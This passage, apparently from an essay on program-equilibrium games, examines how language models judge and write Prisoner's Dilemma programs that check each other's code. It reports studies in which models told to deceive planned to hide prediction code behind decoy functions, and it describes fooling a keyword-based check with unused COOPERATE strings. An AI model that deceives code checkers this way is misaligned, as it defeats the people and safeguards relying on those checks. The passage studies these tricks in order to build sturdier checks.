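The study by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner comes closest to Ada's situation, because the models judged strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their highest accuracy was 88.0%, in a version of the test that hid the strategies' names. They did worse on strategies that use random numbers. But the test covered only ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. A strategy that defects from round 11 would count as cooperative, as would one that cooperates with everyone except Ada. A good judge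 for Ada has to determine whether a strategy would cooperate with Ada in particular.

A language model can still help Faye look for exploiters. If it suggests a program, she can play that program against Ada's and see whether it defects, so she doesn't have to rely on the model's answer. She learns little if the model finds nothing wrong.

### Language models as authors

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs, and told some of the models to deceive. Two players, both run by the model Kimi-K2, wrote programs for ten matches in a row and saw each other's previous program before each new match. On average, the players told to deceive barely outscored their opponents.

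In one case the plan was more deceptive than the program. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the player had worked out how to predict its opponent's next step. Its written plan called for hiding this behind a decoy function that looked like a much simpler method, but the finished program had no decoy and left the prediction code visible.

These results are weak evidence that deception is difficult, because the deceptive players' opponents rewrote their programs after every match, which left no fixed check to study and defeat. A newer model, or one that could try thousands of programs against Ada's check, might do much better.

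In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. In each of ten runs, the model wrote two programs separately, and the two played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

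This shows that independently written programs of this type can cooperate, which exact-match programs can't, but it doesn't show that the similarity checks were responsible. The prompt suggested falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, whenever the code analysis was inconclusive, and two tit-for-tat programs also keep cooperating once they have started.

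The experiment didn't test safety either, since the programs played only each other and the researchers didn't try an exploiter. Some of the methods suggested in the prompt would be easy to fool. One was to count how often the words COOPERATE and DEFECT appear in the opponent's code. Cora could fill her program with unused copies of COOPERATE and then defect.

### Counting false rejections

Random sampling works much better for false rejections. Honest authors don't choose their programs to defeat the check, so a sample of their work is a fair guide to what Ada will meet. Faye can give several programmers the same description of Ada's strategy and ask each to write it independently. If Ada's check rejects 30 of 200 such programs that would have cooperated, the true false-rejection rate is probably between 10% and 20%, provided future partners resemble the sample.

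Faye should play each variant against Ada's program and count the games in which both cooperate. Ada's and Ben's programs cooperate only if each one's check accepts the other. Faye should also make sure that the variants are honest. *CodeWalk* reports that most of the sampled pairs listed as matching in BigCloneBench, a well-known collection of similar programs, behaved differently when run, so a check that rejected those pairs might have been right.

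A check that requires proof can reject many honest programs. In the experiment with five ordinary programs, a matching check that accepted only what Alive2 could prove would have rejected 78% of the changed functions, nearly all because Alive2 couldn't reach an answer. Ada's program is far shorter than SQLite, so she should do better. Language models reject many honest programs too. In the study by Sun and colleagues, o4-mini recognized 83.0% of the equivalent pairs for the easiest contest problems but only 54.2% for the hardest.

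Ada can't tell from an overall rate what to fix, so Faye should also record why the check rejected each program. If 25 of the 30 rejected programs have the `if` the other way around, one more rewrite rule could let the check accept most of them. Faye would then have to prove that rule sound and search again for exploiters, because a new rule can interact with the old ones.
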